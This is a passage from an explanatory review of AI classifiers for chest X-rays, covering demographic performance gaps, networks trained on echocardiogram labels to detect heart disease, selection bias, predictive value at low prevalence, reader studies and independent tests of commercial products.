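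This pattern has other possible explanations. If younger patients tend to have milder disease, their scores will be lower, and a single threshold will miss more of them even if the network ignores age. Label errors could also contribute, because the labels come from radiologists' reports, and radiologists may overlook disease more often in some groups.

The size and even the direction of a gap also depend on which error rate is compared. This invented example has 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients.

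| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 800 | 300 |
| Sick patients called healthy | 80 (10%) | 75 (25%) |
| Healthy patients called healthy | 120 of 200 (60%) | 595 of 700 (85%) |
| "Healthy" calls that are wrong | 80 of 200 (40%) | 75 of 670 (11%) |

A sick younger patient is more likely to be missed, but a "healthy" result is much more reliable for a younger patient because so few of them are sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal, with "healthy" results more reliable for women and younger people. For triage, the share of sick patients missed is probably the more important measure, since it describes the risk to people who need care.

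Setting a different threshold for each group could equalize the error rates, but the researchers see serious problems with this approach. Small groups have too few films to set a threshold accurately, the number of thresholds grows quickly when groups are defined by combinations of traits, and racial categories have no clear boundaries. The approach might also require deliberately making the program worse for some patients.

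### Race, age and sex in the image

Networks can recognize some of these characteristics directly. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024), a study of ways to reduce this ability, reports that Gichoya and colleagues showed that a network can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray with very high accuracy. Radiologists do far worse at this, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024).

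In 2023, Glocker and colleagues urged caution in interpreting such results. When they resampled test patients to make the groups more alike in makeup and disease frequency, the difference in error rates shrank. They also argued that finding information about race in a network's internal features does not show that the network uses it to detect disease. The features could contain that information without the final layer giving it any weight.

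Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect cardiomegaly, effusion, pneumothorax or "no finding". To measure how much demographic information each network's features contained, they froze the features and trained a new final layer to predict age, race, sex, or sex and race together. For each disease, they also compared the share of cases missed in different groups.

For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the miss rates of standard networks differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Networks whose features contained more information about age also had larger gaps in miss rate between these groups (a correlation of 0.81). This suggests that the networks use age to detect cardiomegaly, though some other property of the networks could explain both.

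It is debatable whether using age in this way is a mistake. Enlarged hearts are more common in older people, and a doctor looking at a borderline film would reasonably take age into account. Suppose a film's appearance is four times as likely with an enlarged heart as with a normal one. If 30% of older patients have enlarged hearts, the odds for an older patient are 0.30/0.70 × 4, or 1.71, which is a probability of 63%. If 5% of younger patients do, the odds for a younger patient are 0.05/0.95 × 4, or 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. Both probabilities are correct, but with a threshold of 50%, the program flags the older patient but not the younger one, even though their films provide equally strong evidence.

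A program therefore can't always have both accurate probabilities in every group and equal miss rates across groups. Among the networks for "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85). A hospital has to decide which of the two matters more for its purpose.

### Corrections at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues also tried methods for reducing the gaps. Some give more weight to films from underrepresented groups, or to the group with the worst results. Others train a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and train the first to make that prediction fail. On new films from MIMIC-CXR, several methods closed the age gap for cardiomegaly with little loss of AUC.

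The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. The team compared results in MIMIC-CXR with those in other collections for 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic. Networks with higher AUCs in MIMIC-CXR consistently had higher AUCs elsewhere, but the gaps between groups were much less predictable.

| Relation between the gap in MIMIC-CXR and the gap elsewhere | Combinations |
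|---|---|
| Negative: networks with smaller gaps in MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere | 5 |
| Weakly positive (correlation below 0.5) | 3 |
| More strongly positive | 8 |

For effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98, so choosing the fairest network in Boston would have worked well elsewhere. But the correlation was −0.50 for pneumothorax in groups defined by sex and race, so the same choice would probably have led to larger gaps at other hospitals. The networks with the smallest gaps at new hospitals were often those whose features contained the least demographic information. Measuring that information is a practical way to choose between networks because it doesn't require films from the new hospital.

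Changing the training images is another option. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering images during training made classifiers fairer and race harder for networks to detect. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used synthetic images to supplement groups and conditions with too few real examples, and *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) applies the idea to chest X-rays. Synthetic X-rays could also introduce new shortcuts, as the unrequested enlarged hearts in RoentMod's images suggest.

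### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Differences between groups persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a model trained on images and text. In MIMIC-CXR, the model's rate of false "no finding" results differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. As in the 2021 study, groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms.

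Rafferty and Rajan tested a DenseNet-161 on new films from the collection it was trained on, and averaged the AUC over their six labels, which include cardiomegaly and effusion.

| Collection | All patients | Women | Men | Under 40 | 40–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.597 | 0.883 | 0.746 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.933 | 0.851 | 0.938 | 0.612 |
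| PadChest | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.958 | 0.682 | 0.966 | 0.824 |

They attribute the differences to how well the training data represented each group. This fits the results for people under 40 in PadChest, who made up only 6% of that collection. But it does not explain why performance there was worse for women than for men, although 53% of the patients were women. Nor does it explain why performance was worse for people aged 65 and over, who were 63% of the patients, than for those aged 40 to 64. Chance may account for some of the lowest figures. The PadChest test set had only about 130 films from people under 40, divided among six labels, and the results have no confidence intervals.

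The AUC for all patients is also higher than the average AUC within age groups. Weighted by each group's share of patients, the averages are about 0.78, 0.87 and 0.86 for the three collections, all well below the figures for all patients. When patients are grouped by sex instead, the difference is no more than about 0.01. The gap for age resembles the result of the pneumonia experiment, in which the AUC for two hospitals together was much higher than for either one alone. Such a gap would arise if the network gave older patients higher scores for diseases that are more common in old age. It means that the overall AUC overstates how well the network can separate sick from healthy people of similar age.

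Comparing sensitivity between age groups at a hospital takes more labeled films than measuring overall sensitivity. With 50 enlarged hearts in each of two groups and a sensitivity of about 75%, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, barely small enough to detect a gap of 20 points.

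## Models trained on echocardiograms to detect heart disease

The classifiers described so far learned from radiologists' reports on X-rays or their readings of them. Some researchers now train networks to predict from a chest X-ray what an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) showed in the same patient. These networks detect weak pumping, abnormal heart walls and valve disease, including conditions that radiologists don't normally diagnose from a chest X-ray, with AUCs mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. But nearly all the evidence comes from patients whose doctors had ordered an echocardiogram. Among people with no suspected heart disease, the great majority of positive results would be wrong.

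### The trouble with cardiomegaly as a label

Simkus and colleagues' comparison with MRI showed that the cardiothoracic ratio misses many enlarged left ventricles. It can also miss left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the muscle of the heart's main pumping chamber, because the muscle can thicken inward without much changing the heart's outline. *Clinical Data, Chest Radiograph and Electrocardiography in the Screening for Left Ventricular Hypertrophy* reported that, among 38 patients, the ratio was above 0.5 in only 7 of the 25 with hypertrophy and in none of the 13 without it.

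Some projects treat the cardiomegaly label as a diagnosis. The review *Neural Computing Advancements in Cardiac Imaging* describes a network that detects "heart failure" with 86% accuracy. Its developers trained it on ChestX-ray14, using the cardiomegaly label as an indicator of heart failure. The 86% therefore measures agreement with labels extracted from radiology reports, not with diagnoses of heart failure.

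A chest X-ray contains information about how the heart works. *Novel Indexes in the Assessment of Cardiac Enlargement Using Chest Radiography* compared measurements on the X-rays of 54 patients with the size and function of the left ventricle. The width of the heart's shadow correlated with the mass of the ventricle's muscle at 0.73. Its correlation with ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, was −0.69, probably because a failing ventricle tends to stretch. The cardiothoracic ratio correlated less strongly with both, at about 0.52 and −0.60. A network might do better than either measurement by combining the heart's width with its shape and the appearance of the lung vessels.

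Researchers hope to find people with Stage B heart failure, in which the heart is already abnormal but the person has no symptoms. Drug treatment at that stage can slow the disease. According to *Diagnostic Tests for Stage B Heart Failure*, chest X-rays have never played a major part in screening for it because other imaging is more sensitive. But X-rays are much cheaper and more common than echocardiograms, so a program that detected even some of these cases on X-rays taken for other reasons could be useful.

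### How researchers pair the two tests

*CheXchoNet* (Elias and Bhave, 2024) describes the approach as pairing a cheap test with labels from a more accurate one. Researchers search a hospital's records for patients who had both a chest X-ray and an echocardiogram within a set period. They take measurements from the echocardiogram report, convert them to yes-or-no labels using standard cut-offs, and attach the labels to the X-ray, without giving the network the echocardiogram itself.

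Unlike labels mined from radiology reports, labels from echocardiograms do not depend on how anyone read the X-ray, so a network trained on them can learn signs that radiologists overlook. Echocardiogram labels also contain errors, since two people measuring the same heart will get slightly different values, but those errors should have little to do with how the X-ray looks.

A long gap between the X-ray and the echocardiogram makes the labels less reliable, because ejection fraction can change within days, for example after a heart attack. But requiring a short gap leaves fewer pairs, and probably sicker patients, since people who have both tests within two weeks are often in the hospital. *Artificial intelligence-based model to classify cardiac functions from chest radiographs* (Ueda, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) allowed 14 days, and the average gap was three or four days. *Deep learning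 to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* (Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) allowed 12 months, because it focused on the size and thickness of the ventricle, which usually change slowly. Its network did about equally well on X-rays with short and long gaps.

Both groups used only PA films, so neither tested its network on patients too ill to stand. Bhave's group left out portable films so that the network could not use the bedside view as a sign of disease.

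### Pumping function and valve disease at four Japanese hospitals

Ueda's group collected 22,551 pairs of chest X-rays and echocardiograms from 16,946 patients at four hospitals in and around Osaka. They trained and internally tested a network on patients from three of the hospitals and kept the fourth, Kashiwara Municipal Hospital, for external validation, with 3,311 pairs from 2,617 patients. The network, an EfficientNet pretrained on everyday photographs, takes a 512 × 512 image and predicts 17 labels at once, nine of which the team treated as its main results.

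The table gives the external results for eight of those nine. The AUC for the ninth, a widened inferior vena cava (the large vein that returns blood from the lower body), was 0.85. Regurgitation means a valve leaks, and stenosis means it does not open fully. The valve labels cover moderate and severe disease. Tricuspid regurgitant velocity is the speed of blood leaking back through the valve between the heart's right chambers, and a high value suggests high pressure in the lung arteries.

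| Label | Positive films | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction below 40% | 168 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) | 82% | 86% | 24% |
| High tricuspid regurgitant velocity | 500 | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Mitral regurgitation | 197 | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 82% | 85% | 26% |
| Mitral stenosis | 6 | 0.86 (0.67–1.00) | 83% | 90% | 2% |
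| Aortic regurgitation | 154 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 88% | 67% | 12% |
| Aortic stenosis | 91 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 79% | 72% | 8% |
| Tricuspid regurgitation | 258 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 87% | 83% | 30% |
| Pulmonary regurgitation | 128 | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | 91% | 68% | 10% |

The result for ejection fraction is impressive for a still image. An older study that Ueda and colleagues cite found that an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray detects a low ejection fraction with a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 79%, both lower than the network's. The network's AUC of 0.92 was about the same as at the three training hospitals (0.92, 0.92 and 0.93). The thresholds chosen on the training hospitals' data still gave a reasonable balance of sensitivity and specificity at the fourth hospital, whereas other networks' thresholds missed most enlarged hearts at Stanford. But that fourth hospital is in the same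 region as the other three, so this was probably an easier test than a hospital in another country would have been.

The result for mitral stenosis is almost uninformative. Only six external films came from patients with moderate or severe disease. The network flagged five of them, which gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of 36% to 100%. The training set also had few such films, 92 out of 17,293.

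It is less clear whether the network detects particular valve problems or just an abnormal heart. The labels overlap, because a stretched left ventricle often pulls the mitral valve open and makes it leak. A network that gave a high score to every large, abnormal heart could get a respectable AUC for several labels. A good test would be whether the network can identify which valve is affected when all the patients have valve disease.

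Visible signs of treatment could also have given the network clues. The team excluded patients with a surgically repaired or replaced valve, since an artificial valve may be visible on an X-ray. It did not list pacemakers or implanted defibrillators among its exclusions, and a low ejection fraction is a common reason to implant a defibrillator. The heatmaps for ejection fraction were concentrated on the heart, where the wires of these devices also appear, so they do not rule out that the network used the wires. Haupt, Maurer and Thomas (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, found that most studies of heart imaging judge such maps by eye instead of measuring how well they work.

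### Thickened and stretched ventricles at Columbia and Stanford

Bhave's group trained a DenseNet-121 to detect severe left ventricular hypertrophy and a dilated (stretched) left ventricle, using 71,589 films of 24,689 patients from Columbia University's medical center in New York. They validated it externally on 8,003 films of 4,657 patients from Stanford.

The network also receives the patient's age and sex. It first estimates, in centimeters, the thickness of the wall between the ventricles, the thickness of the left ventricle's back wall, and the left ventricle's inner diameter. It then uses these estimates to calculate the probability that a measurement is over the cut-off. Severe hypertrophy means a wall thicker than 1.5 cm in men or 1.4 cm in women, and dilation means a diameter above 5.9 cm in men or 5.3 cm in women. For example, if the network estimates a man's wall at 1.3 cm and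 the estimate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, the cut-off is one standard deviation above the estimate, so the probability of severe hypertrophy is 16%.

Measurements preserve information that a yes-or-no label discards. A heart wall 1.49 cm thick and one 1.0 cm thick would both be labeled negative, although the first is much closer to disease. *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information in Chest X-Ray-Based Severe Left Ventricular Hypertrophy Classifiers* describes direct classification of severe hypertrophy as difficult because the changes are subtle and the heart's structures overlap in a flat image.

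| Label | Positive films, Columbia | AUC, Columbia | Positive films, Stanford | AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hypertrophy | 7.3% | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) | 10.3% | 0.67 (0.65–0.69) |
| Dilated left ventricle | 4.0% | 0.80 (0.77–0.84) | 17.1% | 0.78 (0.76–0.79) |
| Either (composite) | 10.7% | 0.80 (0.78–0.83) | 25.2% | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) |

The paper's abstract describes performance at Stanford as similar, which is fair for dilation but not for hypertrophy. If scores for patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width, a drop in AUC from 0.79 to 0.67 would reduce sensitivity at 90% specificity from 44% to 25%.

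Much of this drop doesn't show in the composite score because the two hospitals had different mixes of disease. Of the positive films in Columbia's test set, 69% showed severe hypertrophy and 37% showed dilation, with a few showing both. At Stanford, the figures were 41% and 68%. The composite therefore mainly measured how well the model detected hypertrophy at Columbia and dilation at Stanford, and dilation detection transferred well. With Columbia's mix of cases, the composite AUC at Stanford would probably have been below 0.76.

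Bhave and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop, including differences in X-ray equipment, patients and how echocardiograms are read. They also trained a network to identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right, but this does not show which difference caused the drop.

Differences in how staff measure echocardiograms might explain why performance fell most for hypertrophy. At Columbia, the standard deviation between patients is about 0.25 cm for wall thickness and about 0.65 cm for the ventricle's diameter. If one hospital's staff place their measuring points 1 mm farther apart, wall thickness shifts by 0.4 standard deviations and diameter by only 0.15. Many more patients would then cross the cut-off for hypertrophy than for dilation. Remeasuring a few hundred echocardiograms from each hospital by a single method would test this.

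A drop of 0.12 is large for this field. *Optimization of Cardiovascular Diagnosis Through Artificial Intelligence Applied to Thoracic Radiological Images* (Puentes Aguila, Ramírez Isaza and colleagues, 2026) includes six studies of chest X-rays or CT scans that gave both an internal and an external AUC for the same heart condition. The median change was a drop of 0.045, with results ranging from a drop of 0.130 to a gain of 0.033. The composite's drop of 0.04 is about typical.

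### Fifteen radiologists and the same films

Bhave's group compared the network with 15 radiologists on 408 films, half from each hospital. A third of the films were positive for the composite label. The radiologists had 11.4 years of experience on average. Ten of them worked at academic centers and five at community hospitals. The group asked the radiologists to mark cardiomegaly as they would in everyday practice.

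The network's curve passed above the results of all 15 radiologists. The radiologists' consensus vote had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 73%. At the same specificity, the network's sensitivity was 71%.

The lead over the consensus amounts to about 7 of the 136 patients with disease, which could easily be chance. The lead over individual radiologists is more convincing because it held for all 15. But the radiologists judged whether the heart looked enlarged, while the network had learned to predict the reference standard, which was whether an echocardiogram showed a severely thickened or dilated ventricle. The researchers tried to reduce this mismatch by excluding films from patients with an enlarged right ventricle or a large collection of fluid around the heart, which also widen the heart's shadow. They also told the radiologists that they would be competing with a program for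 detecting hypertrophy or dilation. Still, radiologists do not train to recognize hypertrophy on a film. The result therefore supports the claim that films contain information beyond heart size more strongly than the claim that the network reads films better than a radiologist.

### Removing patients with pacemakers

To test whether their network used pacemakers, defibrillators or transplants as shortcuts, Bhave's group searched the radiology reports for mentions of them. The search was correct for 95% of 200 films checked by hand. They then retrained and retested the network without patients who had pacemakers or defibrillators, without those who had a heart or lung transplant, and without both groups. The AUC for the composite label did not change significantly.

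This is the most direct evidence so far that a chest X-ray classifier for heart disease does not depend on pacemakers. It doesn't rule out that the classifier uses other traces of treatment. The group had no way to identify patients with sternotomy wires, which hold the breastbone together after open-heart surgery and are easy to see on an X-ray. Some heatmaps for the network's earlier layers also highlighted pacemakers, although they usually highlighted the heart more strongly.

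Other researchers can repeat these tests because the Columbia films are now public, though users have to register and sign a data agreement. The collection, CheXchoNet, contains all 71,589 films with the three measurements, the disease labels, the patient's age and sex, and markers for pacemakers, defibrillators and transplants. Researchers can use the measurements to set their own cut-offs, for instance to study milder hypertrophy. Elias and Bhave reduced the images to 224 × 224 pixels. The echocardiographic data do not include ejection fraction or valve disease, so researchers cannot use this collection alone to check Ueda's findings.

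### Enlarged chambers and CT scans

Another group trained separate networks to detect enlargement of the left ventricle and of the left atrium, the chamber that receives blood from the lungs. The left atrium lies at the back of the heart, so it can grow considerably without widening the heart's outline. According to a summary by the European Society of Radiology, the atrium network outperformed cardiothoracic radiologists, and the radiologists did better when they used it. The network detected 142 of 200 cases (71%) of moderate-to-severe enlargement among people having a health check. Its usefulness for screening also depends on how many healthy people it flagged.

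*An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction from non-contrast chest computed tomography* applied the same pairing method to CT, using 34,058 pairs of echocardiograms and chest scans. The AUC for detecting an ejection fraction below 50% was 0.786 in the internal test and 0.762 at another institution. These scores are well below Ueda's 0.92 for X-rays, even though CT shows the heart in three dimensions. The cut-off probably explains part of the difference. A heart with an ejection fraction of 48% is much like one at 52%, so a cut-off of 50% leaves many cases on either side that are hard to classify.

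### Positive predictive value when disease is rare

Of the patients whom Ueda's network flagged for a low ejection fraction, 24% really had one. The same program would have a very different positive predictive value in a group where the condition is rarer. If a share p of people have the condition,

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

At Kashiwara, about 5% of the films came from patients with an ejection fraction below 40%. The table applies the network's sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 86% to 100,000 people at that prevalence and at two lower ones.

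| Prevalence | People with the condition | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,100 | 13,300 | 24% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 820 | 13,860 | 5.6% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 41 | 13,993 | 0.3% |

The number of false alarms hardly differs between the three groups, because nearly everyone in them is healthy, but the number of real cases among the people flagged varies with prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.05%, about 340 flagged people would need an echocardiogram to find one with a low ejection fraction.

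Raising the threshold would make positive results more reliable, but the program would miss more patients. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 implies a sensitivity of 82% at a specificity of 86%, exactly as Ueda's group found. At a specificity of 99%, the same curves imply a sensitivity of 37%, so the program would miss almost two thirds of patients. The positive predictive value would then be 66% at 5% prevalence, 27% at 1% and 1.8% at 0.05%, where 98% of positive results would still be wrong.

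A high negative predictive value can also mislead. At Kashiwara, the value for low ejection fraction was 99%, but a program that classified everyone as healthy would have scored 95%. The drop in risk after a negative result, from about 5% to about 1%, is more informative.

### DLLV in people having health checks

*AI Finds Heart Dysfunction in Standard Chest X-Rays* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* of a network called DLLV. Its developers trained DLLV on 32,135 pairs from 24,674 patients. To focus it on the heart, they used counterfactual learning, which generally means comparing a network's output for an image with its output for an altered version of that image.

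| Test group | People | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary (specialist referral) hospital | 5,440 | – | 0.86 |
| First health-check group | 28,034 | 12 | 0.92–0.97 across the two groups |
| Second health-check group | 6,085 | 7 | 0.92–0.97 across the two groups |

The cases are people with an ejection fraction below about 40%. DLLV detected all 12 in the first group and all 7 in the second. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be much lower than 100%. The 95% confidence interval starts at 74% for the first group and 59% for the second. The AUCs are imprecise for the same reason. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUC of 0.95 based on 12 cases has a standard error of about 0.04.

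Twelve cases among 28,034 people is a prevalence of 0.04%, slightly below the lowest prevalence in the earlier table. A program with the sensitivity and specificity of Ueda's network would find about 10 of the 12 and wrongly flag about 3,900 other people. At that sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.7% for even one in ten positive results to be correct.

DLLV had an AUPRC of 0.04 in both health-check groups. Yesil reports that the network raised detection rates 87-fold and 37-fold over the prevalence in the two groups. These multiples are probably the AUPRC divided by the prevalence, since multiplying them by the two prevalences gives 3.7% and 4.3%, which both round to 0.04. They are a fair measure of how far the ranking improves on chance, but a person with a positive result would still very probably be healthy.

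The developers estimate that using DLLV to decide who needs an echocardiogram could cut the number of scans by up to 85%. If that figure applies to the larger group, about 4,200 people would need a scan to find the 12 cases. That is 350 scans per case, compared with about 2,300 if everyone were scanned. A clinic that already gives everyone an echocardiogram would therefore do far fewer scans. But most people who have a chest X-ray never get an echocardiogram, so a health system that does not scan everyone would do about 4,200 extra scans.

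Yesil discusses DLLV alongside a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* that compares end-to-end networks, which predict ventricular dysfunction directly from the X-ray, with label-based models, which work through named findings such as an enlarged heart. The choice matters for screening because an end-to-end network can use any pattern in the image, while a doctor can check a label-based model's findings before ordering a scan.

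### Who gets an echocardiogram

A dataset that pairs chest X-rays with echocardiograms includes only people who had both tests, and doctors usually order an echocardiogram because they suspect a heart problem. This selection affects more than the prevalence of disease in the dataset, and Ueda and colleagues acknowledge that it may have biased their results.

In an invented example, 10,000 people have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have a low ejection fraction. A program flags 60 of those 100 and 990 of the other 9,900. The doctors have not seen the program's output, but they notice the same large hearts, so they order an echocardiogram for half of the people it flagged and a tenth of the rest.

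| | Everyone with an X-ray | Those who also had an echocardiogram |
|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction, flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Low ejection fraction, not flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Normal, flagged | 990 | 495 |
| Normal, not flagged | 8,910 | 891 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 88% |
| Specificity | 90% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | 5.7% | 5.7% |

A researcher with only the second column would conclude that the program misses 12% of cases, when it misses 40%. Most of the missed patients have normal-looking films, so few of them get an echocardiogram and enter the dataset. The dataset also understates specificity, because it has too many healthy people with large hearts. The AUC, here the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 0.75 for everyone and 0.76 in the paired data, so it can be nearly correct even when the error rates are badly wrong.

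If researchers know how likely each person was to get an echocardiogram, they can correct for this by weighting each patient by one divided by that probability. In the example, the 30 flagged cases count double, as 60, the 4 unflagged ones count ten times, as 40, and the sensitivity returns to 60%. Real decisions about who gets an echocardiogram also depend on symptoms, family history and whether the patient can afford the scan, and the records may lack much of this information.

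The selection also changes which people the program must distinguish. Many hospital patients with a normal ejection fraction have another heart or lung problem that makes their films look abnormal, whereas most people with a normal ejection fraction in a health-check group are well, so a failing heart stands out more. This would explain why DLLV had a higher AUC in the health-check groups than at the tertiary hospital, and it suggests that specificity could be higher in screening than in hospitals. Sensitivity may be lower, because people without symptoms tend to have milder disease.

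Bhave's group tried to get closer to a screening population by testing only X-rays taken in the 12 months before a patient's first recorded echocardiogram at Columbia. The AUC for the composite label was again 0.80, with a wider interval of 0.75 to 0.86. This makes it less likely that the network was mainly detecting the effects of treatment. But doctors ordered an echocardiogram for all these patients within a year of the X-ray, so many may already have had symptoms when the X-ray was taken.

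The health-check groups come closest to a real screening test, since their members presumably had an echocardiogram as part of the check rather than because a doctor was worried. They may still be healthier than the general population, because people who attend such checks often look after their health, and those who already know they have heart failure have less reason to go.

Selection could also hide unfairness. Bhave's group found no significant difference in the composite AUC between Black and White patients, Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, or men and women, but that comparison covers only people whose doctors sent them for a scan. If doctors more often overlook heart disease in one group, the overlooked patients are missing from the data, and analyzing the existing pairs can't show whether the program would have caught them. Puentes Aguila and colleagues found results by sex, age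 or ethnicity in only 11 of the 44 studies they reviewed.

Giving echocardiograms to a random sample of people who have chest X-rays would avoid the problem, but finding 50 people with a low ejection fraction would take about 5,000 scans at a prevalence of 1%, and 100,000 at 0.05%. Another design needs fewer scans: scan everyone the program flags and a random sample of those it does not, then weight that sample to represent everyone unflagged. At 1% prevalence, with the error rates of Ueda's network, 10,000 people would produce about 1,470 flagged films. Scanning all of those people and 1,500 of the remaining 8,530 would require fewer than 3,000 echocardiograms. But the 1,500 would include only about 3 of the 18 cases the program missed, so the estimate of its sensitivity would be rough.

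## Evaluations with clinicians and in working hospitals

A network's test-set score does not measure its effect on doctors or patients. Reader studies suggest that doctors find more abnormalities when a program assists them. Independent tests of commercial products have been less encouraging, and one product missed three quarters of the enlarged hearts that radiologists had reported. When a Turkish hospital invited outpatients for heart tests after a program flagged them, most of those who came had heart failure, but the program had probably flagged only about one in seven of all patients with the condition. None of these studies measured whether patients' health improved.

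### Reading X-rays with and without a program

In a reader study, doctors interpret the same films with and without a program's output. The 2019 CheXpert study and Bhave and colleagues' study with 15 radiologists instead compared a network with doctors working alone.

*Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Chest-CAD run by its maker, the US company Imagen Technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared Chest-CAD for sale. It draws boxes around suspicious areas and sorts them into eight categories. The "cardiac" category includes an enlarged heart, calcified valves and suspected fluid around the heart.

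A newer study tested qXR-Detect, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai. According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter, each doctor read every film once with the program and once without it, in two sessions at least 28 days apart.

| | Chest-CAD | qXR-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 6 radiologists, 18 other doctors | 18 radiologists, emergency doctors and family doctors |
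| Test set | 238 examinations from 9 US centers | 301 films |
| Sensitivity, without and with the program | 76%, 86% | 89%, 93% |
| False-positive rate, without and with | 16%, 13% | 44%, 38% |
| AUC, without and with | 0.773, 0.874 | 0.847, 0.872 |

These figures combine all types of abnormality. For qXR-Detect, the FDA document also gives results for a category that groups the heart with the mediastinum and the roots of the lungs. The measure used, the wAFROC, is roughly the chance that a reader marks a real abnormality in the right place and rates it as more suspicious than anything on a normal film. For this category, the wAFROC rose from 0.686 to 0.777, one of the largest gains. It is unclear how much of that gain came from enlarged hearts.

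Doctors without radiology training benefited most from Chest-CAD. With the program, internal medicine doctors' AUC rose from 0.800 to 0.895, almost the same as radiologists' AUC, which rose from 0.865 to 0.900. Non-radiologists' median reading time fell from 107 to 98.5 seconds per case, while radiologists' hardly changed.

The Chest-CAD study measured only agreement with radiologists, since its reference standard was a radiologist panel's majority opinion of the images. The same people may have labeled both the training and test films, because the published descriptions of both groups give 17 radiologists with a median of 14 years' experience. If so, the program had learned their habits and then steered the study's readers toward them, which would have favored the program.

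Doctors using Chest-CAD also seem to have done worse than the program alone, which had a sensitivity of 91% and a false-positive rate of 11% in a separate test on 20,000 examinations. The 238 examinations in the reader study may have been harder. If they were not, the doctors must sometimes have overruled the program when it was right.

Reader studies also take place under unusual conditions. Anderson and colleagues gave the doctors no information about the patients, so the doctors knew no more than the program did. A doctor who knows that a patient has swollen legs and wakes up breathless will look harder for an enlarged heart, and may gain less from a program's prompt. Disease was also far more common in the test sets than in ordinary practice. In the Chest-CAD study, 32% of the reference labels for the heart were positive.

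### Commercial products on consecutive patients

*Navigating the Spectrum* points out that test sets with an unusually large share of abnormal films can make a program look more accurate than it would be in practice. To avoid this, independent researchers have run commercial products on all eligible patients from a given period.

Gobira, Moreira do Amaral and colleagues tested ChestEye, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, at a public hospital in São Paulo (*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, 2025). Nearly all the patients were outpatients. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues compared two unnamed products at a referral hospital in Ankara (*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, 2026). López Alcolea and colleagues tested Arterys MICA on emergency patients (*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence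 in Chest Radiographs*, 2024).

| Product | Patients | Finding | Reference standard | Positives | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestEye | 1,470 | Enlarged heart | Radiologists' reports | 116 | 25% | 1.5% |
| ChestEye | 1,470 | Pleural effusion | Radiologists' reports | 20 | 65% | 1.1% |
| Vendor A | 1,680 | Pleural effusion | CT, if also visible on the X-ray | 482 | 84% | 15% |
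| Vendor B | 1,680 | Pleural effusion | CT, if also visible on the X-ray | 482 | 61% | 6% |
| Arterys MICA | 784 | Pleural effusion | A senior radiologist | – | 60% | – |

The studies of ChestEye and Arterys MICA measured only agreement with radiologists. A radiology resident reading the same emergency films had a sensitivity of 67% for effusion, slightly higher than the program's.

ChestEye missed 87 of the 116 enlarged hearts. Gobira and colleagues report an accuracy of 93% for this finding, but a program that never flagged anyone would have been almost as accurate, because 92% of the patients had no enlarged heart in their reports.

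A threshold that was too high for this hospital could explain the low sensitivity, as it could for the networks that missed most enlarged hearts at Stanford. ChestEye gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers could not test whether a lower threshold would have helped. Sensitivity could also have been low because the radiologists often reported slight enlargement, which ChestEye's developers may not have meant it to flag. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and two radiologists checked only a sample of them.

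The Ankara study has a stronger reference standard. Every patient had a CT scan. For findings that can change quickly, such as effusion, the scan was within two days of the X-ray. Radiologists looked for each abnormality on the CT and then decided whether it was visible on the X-ray. They excluded 192 of the 674 effusions seen on CT because they judged them invisible on the X-ray, mostly because there was too little fluid. If the programs missed all 192, their sensitivity for all effusions seen on CT would be 60% for vendor A and 44% for vendor B.

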